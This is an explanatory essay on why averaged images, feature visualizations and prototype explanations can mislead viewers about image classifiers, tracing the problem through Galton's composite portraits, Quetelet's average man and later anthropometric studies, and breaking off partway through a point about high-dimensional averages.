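# When class averages, feature visualizations and prototypes mislead about neural networks

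## What are class averages, feature visualizations and prototype explanations?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cow, horse or school bus. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are set by training on labelled photographs rather than by a programmer. Anyone with access to the program can inspect the weights, but reading several million numbers does not help a person understand why it labelled a particular photograph "cow". Researchers therefore often explain a classifier with a picture, such as the average of all the photographs in a class, a synthetic image that makes one part of the network respond strongly, or a piece of a training photograph with which the network compares new ones. It is hard to say what these pictures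 are evidence for, because a picture that is accurate about one thing can lead a viewer to believe something else that is false.

### From pixels to a class score

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers. A common size is 224 by 224 pixels with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or about 150,000 numbers in total. The network passes them through a series of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies the numbers x from the previous layer by weights w, sums the results and adds a constant b. In a common design, it then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is called the unit's activation: activation = max(0, w·x + b). In image networks, "unit" often means a channel, which applies the same weighted sum to a small patch at every position in the image and so responds to the same pattern wherever it appears.

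Early layers respond to simple things and later layers to more complicated ones. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes how units in GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, respond to edges in the earliest layers, then to textures, and then to patterns and parts of objects in later layers. A layer's activations form a vector, a long list of numbers, and the space of all such vectors is called a latent space. Two photographs can be close together in latent space even if their pixels have little in common.

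The last layer has one unit per class, and each unit outputs that class's score, or logit. The softmax formula turns the scores s into probabilities. The probability of class k is e^(s_k) divided by the sum of e^(s_j) over all classes j. If the only classes are cow, horse and camel, with scores of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 percent. The class with the highest score is the network's decision.

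### Making the three kinds of picture

To make a class average, a researcher adds up all the images in a class pixel by pixel and divides by the number of images. Activation vectors can be averaged the same way, but the result is a vector rather than a picture. Francis Galton used the same idea from 1877 on, when he superimposed aligned portraits of several people on one photographic plate. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) measured how varied its images were by the compressed file size of each class's average image. Very different images average to a blur, or in the extreme case to plain grey, which compresses to a smaller file than the sharper average of similar images. Averages also help find faults in a dataset. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) recommends sorting images by pose before averaging them, and points out that a class average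 can expose visual cues that a classifier could exploit as a shortcut.

To make a feature visualization, a researcher starts with an image of random noise and chooses a unit, which may be a single neuron, a channel or the score of a whole class. The researcher computes how making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would change the unit's activation, then adjusts the pixels a little to raise it. Repeating this many times turns the noise into curves, fur or something like a dog's face. This process is called activation maximization. *Feature Visualization* (2017) made it widely known.

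Prototype explanations come from specially designed networks. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built to recognize bird species in *This Looks Like That*. It stores ten vectors in latent space, called prototypes, for each species. Training replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, so that the patch can be shown to represent the prototype. To classify a new photograph, the network measures how close the photograph's patches are to the prototypes, and a weighted sum of these similarities gives the class scores. Chen and colleagues argue that such an explanation, unlike a feature visualization, shows steps that the network actually carries out. That is true of the vector comparisons, but a viewer compares the image patches instead.

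### Four claims that one picture may seem to support

Suppose that one of these pictures, for the class "cow", shows a good deal of grass. A viewer could draw any of four conclusions from it:

- about what the class looks like in the data: photographs with the label "cow" usually contain grass;
- about what excites a unit most: an image full of grass gives the cow unit its highest activation;
- about what the network uses on ordinary inputs: a change to the grass in an ordinary photograph changes the cow score;
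- about what the network needs in order to decide as it does: without the grass, it would give the photograph another label.

Each of these can be true while the next one is false.

Grass may appear throughout the data without contributing to the cow unit's activation. A class average is computed from the pixels alone, so it is the same for a network that relies on grass, one that ignores it, and one that has not been trained. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) describes an experiment on PlantVillage, a collection of plant photographs, in which a model given only eight background pixels from each image reached 49 percent accuracy, against 2.6 percent for guessing. The background therefore carries a lot of information about the label, but this result doesn't show whether a model given the whole leaf as well would use the background.

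*White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (Borji and Lin, 2019) also gives direct evidence that a class average leaves out most of what a good classifier computes. It used the averages as a classifier, giving each test image the label of the class average it matched best. On handwritten digits, which are centred and much alike, this method was 63.1 percent accurate, while a small neural network reached 99.2 percent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it was 28.69 percent accurate, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

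Suppose grass does excite the cow unit most. *Feature Visualization* reasonably argues that optimization separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the causes in real photographs, because it favors only changes that raise the activation. But what excites a unit most may not be what excites it in ordinary photographs. Imagine a unit whose activation is 1 for photographs that contain a cow's head and 0 for those that don't, but 10 for a dense, perfectly regular weave of green blades not found in any meadow. Activation maximization may well end at the weave, and a viewer who concludes that grass drives the unit will be wrong about practically every photograph a camera takes. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2024) makes the general point that knowing where a function has its maximum lets you predict little about the rest of the function, unless you already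 know a lot about it.

Whether a network that uses grass to recognize a cow also needs it depends on how far the cow score is ahead of the others. In the earlier example, the scores were 4 for cow, 2 for horse and 1 for camel. If replacing the pasture with a plain grey background lowers the cow score to 3, the probability of "cow" falls from about 84 to 67 percent. The network was using the grass, but the label stays the same. In another photograph, a fence hides half the animal and the cow score starts at only 2.5. Losing the same one point lowers it to 1.5, below the horse score of 2, so the label changes to "horse" and the network did need the grass. Because need can vary from one photograph to another, a single picture for a whole class is badly suited to showing it.

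Cows and grass are a standard example of this problem. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that networks fail to classify a cow correctly in an unexpected place such as a beach. It explains that if most cows in the training data stand on grassland, a network can succeed by detecting grass, though nobody intended it to. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) tests how well recognition carries over to new places, using pictures from twenty camera traps. Each trap stays at one location, so it records nearly the same background every time.

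*Noise or Signal* (2020) measured how much networks depend on backgrounds by comparing their accuracy on objects with a background typical of their class and on objects with a random background. Both sets of images were edited in similar ways, so the drop in accuracy reflects the change of background rather than the editing. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) made a much larger comparison, covering 35 vision models. Placing the cut-out object on black, white or noise lowered accuracy by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. When the object was removed and the hole painted over, six representative models still identified the right class out of a thousand for 13.3 percent of the images on average. For objects placed on backgrounds from other classes, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower with the most distant classes than with the most closely related ones.

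Bersch and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on the object and get some help from its surroundings. The results fit that conclusion, but networks may use backgrounds more widely than a drop of 12 to 16 points suggests, because accuracy misses cases where the background changes the score without changing the label. The reliance on object and background also varies from image to image. In examples from *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), CLIP, a model that matches images with text, recognizes a water ouzel from the water around the bird, but mistakes a jaguar for a cheetah using evidence from the animal itself.

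### When a picture misrepresents a network

A picture misrepresents a network if a careful viewer who relies on it wrongly predicts how the network responds to ordinary inputs (natural images of the kind it was built for) or to changes in them. Examples of such changes are replacing grass with sand and removing a cow's head.

Geirhos and colleagues propose the test of prediction. They observe that the literature promises "understanding" of a unit, which they take to mean that someone who understands the unit should be able to say something correct about its activation on a new image. They distinguish an exact prediction, a prediction within some margin of error, and a very modest prediction of whether the activation will be closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum. A picture can be good enough for one of these predictions but not for a stricter one, so misrepresentation is a matter of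 degree.

The definition has to include changes to inputs because a wrong belief can produce correct predictions for a long time. A viewer who thinks a network responds only to grass, when it actually responds to the animal, will correctly predict "cow" for pictures of cows in pastures. A picture of an empty meadow or a cow on a beach would reveal the error.

On this definition, a blurred or ugly picture does not misrepresent anything if it leads to correct predictions. A class average remains an accurate summary of the photographs even if a network ignores half of what the average shows. It misleads only when someone presents or reads it as a description of the network.

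### Why a sharp picture persuades

The sharpness of these pictures has little to do with how well they predict a network's behaviour, though people tend to trust a picture more if they can recognize what is in it. A class average is sharp when the photographs in the class are alike and well aligned, and a prototype patch is sharp because it is part of a photograph. Much of a feature visualization's clarity comes from constraints that researchers add to the optimization. *Feature Visualization* reports that without these constraints, the result is mostly high-frequency noise to which the network still responds strongly. Constraints learned from real images give the most photorealistic results, but they make it unclear which parts of the picture come from the network and which from the constraint.

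A viewer who sees a bird's head in the picture draws on what they know about birds' heads and readily assumes that the network responds to the same thing. Psychologists use the term confirmation bias for the habit of finding support for a proposition that has already been suggested. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) looked for this bias in how people judge explanations of image classifiers. They ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with a model's prediction and an explanation, but without the name of the species, and judged whether the prediction was right. Of the four explanation methods, GradCAM and BagNet mark important regions of the photograph with a heat map, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree show prototypes.

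| Method | Correct predictions that participants accepted | Wrong predictions that participants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. They did only slightly better when they saw explanations for four candidate species side by side and had to pick the right one. For photographs that the model had classified correctly, they picked the right species 54.5 percent of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8 percent with ProtoTree, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

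The study has no group that saw predictions without explanations, because the species names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge by. It therefore cannot separate the effect of the pictures from a general tendency to agree with a computer. Two other experiments did include predictions without explanations, and their results differ somewhat. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people estimated ages from photographs of faces with a model's help. Faulty explanations did not significantly lower their trust in the model, and most participants called the explanations reasonable even when the highlighted regions clearly missed the face. Random explanations scored 4.71 out of 7 on this kind of question, and good ones scored 5.37. The pictures had little effect on trust in either direction. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification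 Model* (2024) found that when the model was wrong, participants' confidence in it tended to rise with the amount of explanation they saw. Together, the results suggest that viewers are poor at noticing when an explanation is bad. It is less certain whether good-looking explanations make them more credulous, and none of the three experiments tested class averages or feature visualizations.

Prototypes call for more specific caution because patches that a model scores as similar may not look similar to people. Kim and colleagues also asked participants how similar the matched patches looked, and compared the answers with the model's similarity scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, which is practically none. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) also distinguish between what looks alike to a person and what lies close together in a network's latent space, and they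 warn that visual confirmation bias can hide the difference. If two patches both show a bird's wing, the wing looks like a reason for the decision, even if some other property of the patches brought their vectors together.

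## What did Galton's composite portraits show?

Francis Galton (1822–1911), an English statistician, wanted to know whether people of one kind, such as violent criminals or patients with tuberculosis, share a type of face. He expected that averaging their photographs would reveal it. He described in detail how he chose and combined the photographs, so a reader can still work out which of his findings came from the people and which from the procedure.

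Galton's purpose in making composite portraits was eugenic. In *Inquiries into human faculty and its development* (1883), he introduced the word "eugenics" and asked whether society ought to replace what he called "inefficient human stock". He thought composites were the most suitable way to find the central physical type of a race, so that society could encourage the people nearest to that type to have children and restrain those furthest from it. According to Karl Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton* (1924), Galton used faces because he believed that people inherit both mental and physical traits, and he hoped that the face would serve as an index of the mind.

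### From prison photographs to one face

The first photographs came from Sir Edmund Du Cane, the Director-General of Prisons, who had asked Galton to find out whether particular kinds of crime go with particular features. Photoworks' *Francis Galton Family Composite* notes that the sitters did not know of this use. When Galton presented his first results to the Anthropological Institute in 1878, Du Cane explained why he had asked. He argued that if criminals turned out to have special features, their tendency to crime was born or bred in them, and the authorities could curb it only by intervening very early, if at all. Features that criminals shared would come out clearly in a composite and the rest would blur, so a composite could contradict the idea that they shared any.

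In *Composite portraits and stereoscopic maps* (1909), a chapter of his memoirs, Galton recalls that he began with three full-face portraits, chosen because they were the same size and "not greatly unlike". He cut a window in a card and stretched two threads across it. He laid the card on each portrait so that one thread crossed both pupils and the other ran midway between them, then pricked two holes through the card into the paper. He hung the portraits by these holes on two pins, one behind the other, so that the eyes lined up. A fixed camera photographed each in turn on the same plate, for a third of the normal exposure. *Composite Portraits, Made by Combining Those of Many Different Persons*, which Galton read in 1878, gives the example of eight portraits and a plate that needs eighty seconds of light, so each portrait gets ten seconds.

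If the portraits have tones I₁(p), …, Iₙ(p) at a point p, the composite's tone there is roughly their mean, C(p) = (I₁(p) + … + Iₙ(p)) / n. In a composite of eight faces, a scar on one face keeps about an eighth of its strength, while a mouth in nearly the same place on all eight keeps almost all of its strength.

Galton tried to show that no single face dominated a composite. He combined the same three portraits in all six possible orders, and at least four of the six composites were closely alike. The test was not clean, because he also exposed each successive portrait longer than the one before. By 1881 he had a better demonstration. He drew a card with four discs of different tints at the ends of a cross, added one black dot, and photographed the card four times on one plate with a quarter-turn between exposures. Each disc's place on the plate received the four tints in a different order,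 yet the resulting discs had exactly the same tint. The dot left only a very faint mark in each of four places. Another time he remade a composite without the portrait that seemed to dominate it, and got much the same face.

People still saw individuals in the composites. Galton's friends would insist that one face had prevailed, but they disagreed about which one. A wood engraver who copied a composite of three portraits for the 1878 paper produced an exact likeness of one of the three, though he had never seen that portrait. Galton took this as striking proof that the composite was a true combination. It is also an early example of a viewer turning an average back into one of the individuals in it.

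### Pictorial statistics

Galton called composite portraiture "pictorial statistics". The average height of a dozen men of the same race, chosen at random, varies little from one dozen to the next. He argued that the same must hold for every feature, every tint of skin or hair, and, in a large enough group, the features' relative positions. A picture that averages all of these should therefore be just as stable.

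Galton also thought that a composite, unlike a bare average, shows how much its members differ. Outlines that fall in slightly different places form a band instead of a line. He compared the band to the shot marks on a target, which are densest near the bull's-eye, especially when the marksmen are good. He intended the width of the band, or amount of blur, to measure how far individuals tend to depart from the type.

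According to Galton, a composite makes sense only for what he called a generic group, whose members cluster around a common centre, with middling characteristics much more frequent than extreme ones. He credited this idea of a type to the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet, and warned that a composite of "heterogeneous elements" would be "monstrous and meaningless".

Blur is a weaker gauge of variation than Galton suggested, because it depends on which points the photographer lines up. Galton lined up the eyes, so the eyes are sharp, as he acknowledged. He noted that the ears "become blurred hopelessly", but this doesn't show that ears vary much more than eyes. The critic Allan Sekula made a related objection in a 1986 essay that Francis (2013) quotes in *The criminal subject*. Sekula wrote that only someone who wanted to see a picture of the bell curve would find the type at the centre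 of a composite and the individual at its edges. The middle of a composite is the part of the picture closest to the pupils, so it doesn't correspond to the middle of a bell curve, where most cases lie.

Galton also checked whether composites of different batches agreed. He observed that numerical averages usually begin to agree once they cover twenty or thirty cases. In 1881 he showed a composite of 57 patients with consumption (tuberculosis of the lungs) next to composites of the first 28 of them, the last 27, and 36 that he took indiscriminately. All four were closely alike. Only the first 28 and the last 27 have no patients in common, so the other two composites add little, but the agreement does show that the average is stable. Galton had called such agreement a "perfect test of truth in all statistical conclusions", which is an overstatement, because two batches of consumptives would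 agree just as well if consumptives looked like everybody else. Finding out whether they look different requires a composite of people without the disease.

### Convicts who looked respectable

The first criminal composites combined portraits of men convicted of murder, manslaughter or robbery with violence, and the combined faces looked much better than the individual ones. Galton wrote that the "special villainous irregularities" had disappeared, and that what remained was "not the criminal, but the man who is liable to fall into crime". In 1883 he was more cautious, writing that his convict composites were interesting "negatively rather than positively" because the men were villainous in different ways and the differences had cancelled out.

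This counts against Du Cane's prediction in its simplest form. If most of the men had had an unusually heavy jaw, for example, the composite would have had one too. In the 1878 discussion, Hyde Clarke objected that a mean is artificial, that the criminal characteristics had dropped out, and that Galton had obtained only an average instead of a distinctive type. Pearson, by contrast, thought Galton should have used the composites to argue that criminals are not a distinct physical type. An ordinary-looking composite fits both views, because if several kinds of criminal each had a different telltale feature, averaging them together would blur those features away, and the composite would look as ordinary as one made from men who had none.

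Galton himself continued to believe in criminal types. In an 1877 address, which Pearson summarizes, he had divided the photographs into three groups by crime: murder, manslaughter and burglary; felony and forgery; and sexual offences. He believed that as he sorted and re-sorted them, natural classes of face began to appear, in different proportions in each group. Two years later he told the Royal Institution that two kinds of face were much more common among violent criminals than in the general population. One was broad and massive like Henry VIII's, and the other was weak. He showed five composites of the weak kind, each made from four to nine men, and three of these were "as alike as brothers" although they came from entirely different sets of men. But he had chosen the men to represent that type, so their composites would be expected to look alike, and his reprint of the lecture has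 no figures for the general population.

From the start, Galton argued that composites are better looking than their components because the irregularities that blemish each face differ and average out. He found even a composite of consumptive patients "singularly beautiful". A. L. Austin, an engineer in New Zealand, noticed the effect independently and wrote to Darwin in 1877 that when he merged two ladies' portraits in a stereoscope, the result was more beautiful every time.

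In 1990, the psychologists Judith Langlois and Lori Roggman tested this in *Attractive Faces Are Only Average*. They averaged digitized photographs of faces by computer and asked adults to rate how attractive the results were. The composites scored higher than almost all of the individual faces in them, and their scores rose as more faces were added. Thomas Alley and Michael Cunningham replied in 1991 that averaged faces are attractive but very attractive faces are not average. A 1994 experiment by David Perrett and colleagues supported them. Raters preferred an average of the most attractive faces in a sample to the average of the whole sample. Blending also smooths the skin and makes a face more symmetrical, so average proportions may not fully explain the composites' appeal.

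The exact cause matters less here than the fact that averaging improves a face. A composite of clergymen would also look better than the individual clergymen, so the good looks of a convict composite are not evidence about convicts. The same is true of modern composites of criminals' faces. The fair comparison is with another composite made in the same way from about as many people.

Galton also printed a contrasting composite, of twelve officers and about as many privates of the Royal Engineers, and saw in it "considerable vigour, resolution, intelligence, and frankness". It is a poor control because either the source of the pictures or the selection of the soldiers could account for a difference between the two faces. A lieutenant of the corps took the soldiers' pictures, while the convicts' came from prison files. The corps admitted only men with certain bodily and mental qualifications,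 and Galton then picked the privates from a larger number.

Most of his imitators were less careful still. In 1885 the journal *Science* published composites of American scientists, and Pearson remarks that they prove little more than that all American scientists of those days were hairy. The physiologist Henry Pickering Bowditch came closer to a proper design in 1894, in a magazine article on whether composite photographs are typical pictures. He showed two composites of Saxon soldiers and two of Wends, a Slavic people of eastern Germany. According to a passage that the picture library Alamy quotes, he found the two composites of each group "clearly more like each other than like those of the other race". This at least compares the difference between groups with the difference within them, though only by eye and with two composites per group. Bowditch also saw greater "strength of character"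 in the Wends' square jaws, which an average of faces cannot establish. The online archive Digital Commonwealth records that his composites were shown at the International Exhibition of Eugenics in 1921.

### Types that came from the sorting

Galton devised the composite partly to take human judgement out of the search for types. He wrote that people who pick out "typical" individuals are swayed by exceptional and grotesque features. One Sunday he and a friend sat in Kensington Gardens, planning to point out the first typical John Bull (the stock Englishman of cartoons) who walked past. They watched for many minutes, but neither pointed anyone out.

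Galton still used his own judgement, however, to choose which faces to combine. From 82 photographs of consumptive men, he picked about 18 with "a particular wan look", which he wanted to bring out. He rejected about six of these because they did not conform well with the rest, and averaged the other 12. His selection made it almost inevitable that the composite would show a wan face, and it showed a very striking one.

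Galton also reported, apparently without seeing a difficulty, that he could generally sort any small, random bundle of portraits into about five groups. Four gave fairly clear composites, and the fifth held the faces that did not fit elsewhere. If a random bundle yields four clear types, then finding a few among convicts or patients does not reveal anything particular to those groups. Pearson observes that a composite photographer is tempted to combine faces that fit well together, and that doing so is "almost a mechanical necessity".

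Galton and Frederick Mahomed, a physician at Guy's Hospital in London, tested such a type. Tuberculosis was of some importance to eugenics, and Cornish describes their project in *How tuberculosis became a test case for eugenic theory*. Many people at the time believed that a narrow, oval, delicate face went with phthisis, an older name for tuberculosis. For *An inquiry into the physiognomy of phthisis*, Galton and Mahomed collected photographs of 442 patients from three hospitals, 261 men and 181 women between the ages of 15 and 45. They recorded how far each patient's disease had advanced, how long it had lasted, how it had begun and whether it ran in the family. For comparison, they added 100 men and 100 women with other diseases, this time without selection.

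Pearson reports that the composite of all the phthisis patients looked strikingly like the composite of the patients without phthisis. Galton and Mahomed then made a composite of the narrow oval faces from each group, and these two also looked very similar, as did the composites of broad faces with coarse features. Narrow oval faces were about as common among the phthisis patients (14.3 percent) as in the comparison group (14.0 percent). Among women, they were less common in the phthisis patients (11.6 percent) than in the comparison group (15 percent).

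Galton and Mahomed found no support for the idea that phthisis patients tend to have one particular kind of face. They admitted that they had expected to establish a type, but said they would be almost as satisfied to have refuted an error. They could not tell whether the narrow face was more common in phthisis patients than in healthy people, because they had photographed only the sick. Pearson accepted their result for faces but objected to their further suggestion that no physical characteristics make a person liable to the disease. He considered a hereditary tendency to phthisis well established and saw no reason why it should show in the face.

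The counts were needed because a composite of narrow faces looks the same whether they make up a seventh of the group or nearly all of it. Without the comparison group, the two handsome composites would have seemed to show the two typical faces of people with consumption. Galton comes close to presenting them that way in his memoirs, where he writes that the pictures "show two contrasted types", one fine and attenuated and the other coarse and blunted, and leaves out the 200 other patients.

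### Asylum patients, a horse and a subtraction

Galton could not make good composites of patients at the Hanwell asylum because, he said, their features were "so irregular in different ways". He had explained his success with convicts in a similar way, saying that their peculiarities differed and therefore cancelled out. Both explanations could be true if the patients' faces varied more than the convicts' did. But Galton had sorted at least some of the convicts by resemblance before combining them, so the ease with which their faces blended does not show how much convicts vary. To learn something about the patients from his failure, he would have had to try making composites of an unsorted comparison group, such as asylum attendants.

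Galton came closest to describing how an average can mislead when he wrote about the galloping horse. The photographer Eadweard Muybridge had recently captured the gallop in twenty successive positions, proving that artists were wrong to draw the horse with all four legs stretched out at once. Galton wondered why nobody had ever objected to such drawings. In 1882 he made a composite of all twenty positions, which suggested the artists' horse, but in a very confused way. He then made one composite of the quarter of the stride in which the forelegs are extended, and another of the quarter in which the hind legs are. He cut both in half and joined the front of the first to the back of the second, and the result matched the conventional picture quite well. He inferred that the brain ignores half of what it sees in the gallop because that half is too confused, and combines the rest into a "monstrous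 whole".

This is a guess about the brain, because Galton chose which attitudes to average and where to cut with the artists' horse already in mind. But each half of the picture is a fair average of a real phase of the gallop, and together the halves make a posture that no galloping horse takes. Galton doesn't apply this idea to his portraits in the chapter, but an average brow and an average jaw may never occur in the same person.

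Around 1900 Galton tried the reverse of a composite, which he called "analytical photography". If a positive and a negative of the same picture, both in half tones, lie face to face, they cancel to a uniform grey. He therefore placed a negative of a composite in front of a positive portrait of one of its members, so that the typical features would cancel and leave the individual ones. In the notation above, the result is I₁(p) − C(p). The cancelling worked, but the remaining image was a jumble, with "the non-essentials being as strongly marked as the essentials", and he gave the process up.

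This is probably because the subtraction records only the difference in tone at each point, and a slightly tilted head or a stray lock of hair can change the tones more than the shape of a nose that a friend would recognize. The idea of describing a face by how it differs from an average nevertheless returned in computing. Lila Lee-Morrison, in *Portraits of Automated Facial Recognition* (2019), connects Galton's composites with eigenfaces, an early method of automatic face recognition that begins by subtracting an average face from every photograph.

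## When does an average describe the things that were averaged?

The astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet (1796–1874), from whom Galton took his idea of a type, believed that the average of a population could represent its members, and he called this average the "average man". The arguments about the average man also apply to average pictures, because a picture is also a long list of measurements, and the average of many such lists can be unlike any of them.

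### The average man and the average triangle

*Adolphe Quetelet as Statistician* (Hankins, 1908) traces how Quetelet's claims about the average man grew stronger. In an early study of growth, Quetelet compared the average man to a body's centre of gravity and called him "a fictitious being". By the 1840s, Quetelet was treating the average man as a type, from which other people differ by accident, much as measurements differ from a true value.

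Armatte (2010), in *Statut de la Dispersion*, quotes Quetelet's main argument for this at length. If someone measures the chest of a statue of a gladiator a thousand times, the results form a bell curve around the true value, with half of them within perhaps a millimetre of the average. The curve would be wider if they measured a living man, who breathes, or a thousand sculptors' copies of the statue. Quetelet then compared this with real chest measurements of 5,738 Scottish soldiers. These also formed a bell curve, with a mean of a little over 40 inches and half of the measurements within about 33 millimetres of it. He concluded that nobody could tell the soldiers' measurements from 5,738 clumsy measurements of one man.

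Armatte objects that the spread in the soldiers' measurements is 33 times the spread in the statue's. A better tape measure would reduce the errors in measuring a statue but not the differences between soldiers. A bell curve isn't evidence of a single original either, since it appears whenever many small, independent influences add up. In 1885 the economist Francis Edgeworth described observations as "different copies of one original" and statistics as "different originals affording one generic portrait". Galton's composites are generic portraits in this sense, because they combine different originals.

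Antoine Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician and economist, had raised a more basic objection in 1843. If someone averages each part of a complicated thing separately, the averaged parts may not fit together. He gave the example of right triangles. If one has sides 3, 4 and 5 and another has sides 12, 5 and 13, their sides average to 7.5, 4.5 and 9. In a right triangle the squares of the two shorter sides add up to the square of the longest, but 7.5² + 4.5² = 76.5 and 9² = 81, so the average triangle is not a right triangle. Its largest angle is about 94 degrees. Its area is about 16.8, although the areas of the originals, 6 and 30, average to 18.

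Averaging more triangles would not help, because the longest side of the average is always too long for a right angle unless all the triangles have the same shape. The average angles, as Cournot noted, do add up to 180 degrees, because the angles of every triangle do. Averaging preserves relations that involve only sums, but usually not those that involve squares or products.

Cournot expected the same problem with bodies, since the average sizes of an animal's organs might be incompatible with each other or with the animal's survival. According to *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018), he called the average man physiologically impossible, and in 1888 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand ridiculed Quetelet for placing an average soul in the average body. Cournot had shown that we can't assume a set of bodily averages is possible without checking, though he had not shown that any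 particular set was impossible.

### Ten measurements and no average man

An average can describe a case that is possible but very rare. In *The "Average Man"?* (1952), Gilbert Daniels, a lieutenant at the United States Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory, looked for average men among 4,063 flying personnel. He chose ten body measurements useful in designing clothes, and counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if his value was within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread; on a bell curve, about two thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the mean. Daniels rounded the limits to whole centimetres, which made most of the bands a little wider, and described each band as holding roughly the middle 25 to 30 percent of the men.

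Daniels then applied the measurements one after another, keeping only the men who were average on every one so far. The last column of the table gives the number of men who would have remained if the ten measurements were unrelated. It comes from multiplying the shares of men in the bands.

| Measurement | Men in the average band | Men remaining | Men expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stature | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
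| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

None of the 4,063 men was average on all ten measurements. Daniels concluded that the average man is a "misleading and illusory concept" for design. Multiplication alone makes it nearly certain that nobody would qualify. If each average band held exactly 30 percent of the men and the measurements were unrelated, the expected number of men in all ten bands would be 4,063 × 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.02. An air force would need some 170,000 men to expect a single one. The men in the table dropped out more slowly than this because measurements of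 the same body are correlated. A man of average height, for example, is more likely than others to have an average sleeve length. Two men remained after nine steps, when unrelated measurements would have left practically none.

The result also depends heavily on the width of the band. If "average" meant the middle 90 percent on each measurement, about 35 percent of men would be average on all ten even if the measurements were unrelated. Daniels acknowledged that any definition is arbitrary, but pointed out that most of his bands were at least as wide as a clothing size. He also checked one of the last two men, who was among the most average in the sample, on 100 measurements. The man fell within the middle 40 percent of the population on 62 of them, compared with the 40 expected of a man picked at random, and outside it on the other 38.

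*A contemporary investigation into anthropometric dimensions and applications for design* repeated the exercise seventy years later on two newer collections of body measurements, one military (ANSUR II) and one civilian (CAESAR). It calculated the band somewhat differently. This time a few people passed all ten tests, but never more than three. The highest count came from the military sample with men and women combined, where all three who passed were men. The last women were eliminated after the sixth measurement.

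### Two groups with one average

The women's early exit points to a different problem from the one Daniels found. When a sample contains two groups, its mean lies between the two groups' means and closer to the larger group's, so it may describe the smaller group, or both groups, badly.

Quetelet wrote that if someone mixed a regiment of cuirassiers, who were very tall, with a regiment of much shorter chasseurs, it would still be possible to calculate an arithmetic mean of their heights, but it would not be a true mean. Suppose the two regiments are equally large, with mean heights of 190 and 160 centimetres and a standard deviation of 5 centimetres in each. The overall mean is 175 centimetres. Only about one soldier in 500 is within a centimetre of that height, compared with about 8 percent within a centimetre of 160 and another 8 percent within a centimetre of 190.

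Cournot worked out what such a mixture does to the spread. If two groups make up shares k₁ and k₂ of the whole and have means M₁ and M₂, then

total variance = k₁ × variance of group 1 + k₂ × variance of group 2 + k₁k₂(M₁ − M₂)²,

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. For the two regiments this comes to 25 + 225 = 250, a standard deviation of nearly 16 centimetres. Nine tenths of the variance comes from the gap between the regiments. Someone who knew only the mean and the standard deviation would picture a single crowd of men around 175 centimetres, with a good deal of variation, and would be wrong about nearly everybody.

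A graph of the heights would show the two regiments clearly, but only because their average heights are so far apart. An equal mixture of two bell curves with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Each curve bends downward, like a dome, within one standard deviation of its centre and upward beyond that. If the point halfway between the centres is less than one standard deviation from each, both curves bend downward there, so their sum does too, and the mixture has one peak in the middle. If the halfway point is further away, both curves bend upward there and the sum has a dip.

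The number of peaks in a graph does not prove how many groups were measured. Suppose that men are on average 13 centimetres taller than women and that the standard deviation within each sex is 7 centimetres. The two averages are less than two standard deviations apart, so a graph of everyone's height has a single peak, at a height that is rather tall for a woman and rather short for a man. Two peaks led the French demographer Louis-Adolphe Bertillon to suspect that the conscripts of the Doubs, a department in eastern France, came from two distinct stocks, but Armatte notes that various artefacts affected that example.

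Two groups can overlap on every measurement and still be far apart when the measurements are taken together. If they differ by one standard deviation on each of 25 unrelated measurements, no graph of a single measurement will have two peaks. But by Pythagoras, the distance between the groups' centres is √25, or five, standard deviations, and hardly any member of one group is closer to the other group's centre than to its own. Similarly, in a collection of cows photographed from the side, half facing left and half facing right, a graph of any one pixel's brightness may have only one peak, even though the average picture has a faint head at each end.

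A graph of the whole distribution is useful even when the data contain only one group. Among 100,000 French conscripts, Quetelet found too many men just below the minimum height for service and too few just above it. According to Hankins, he inferred that about 2,000 men had escaped service by passing as two or three centimetres shorter than they were. The fraud would have changed the mean by only about half a millimetre.

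### Why the centre is empty

Even a population with one peak and no hidden groups can have almost no members near its mean if there are enough measurements. Daniels used ten measurements, whereas a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values.

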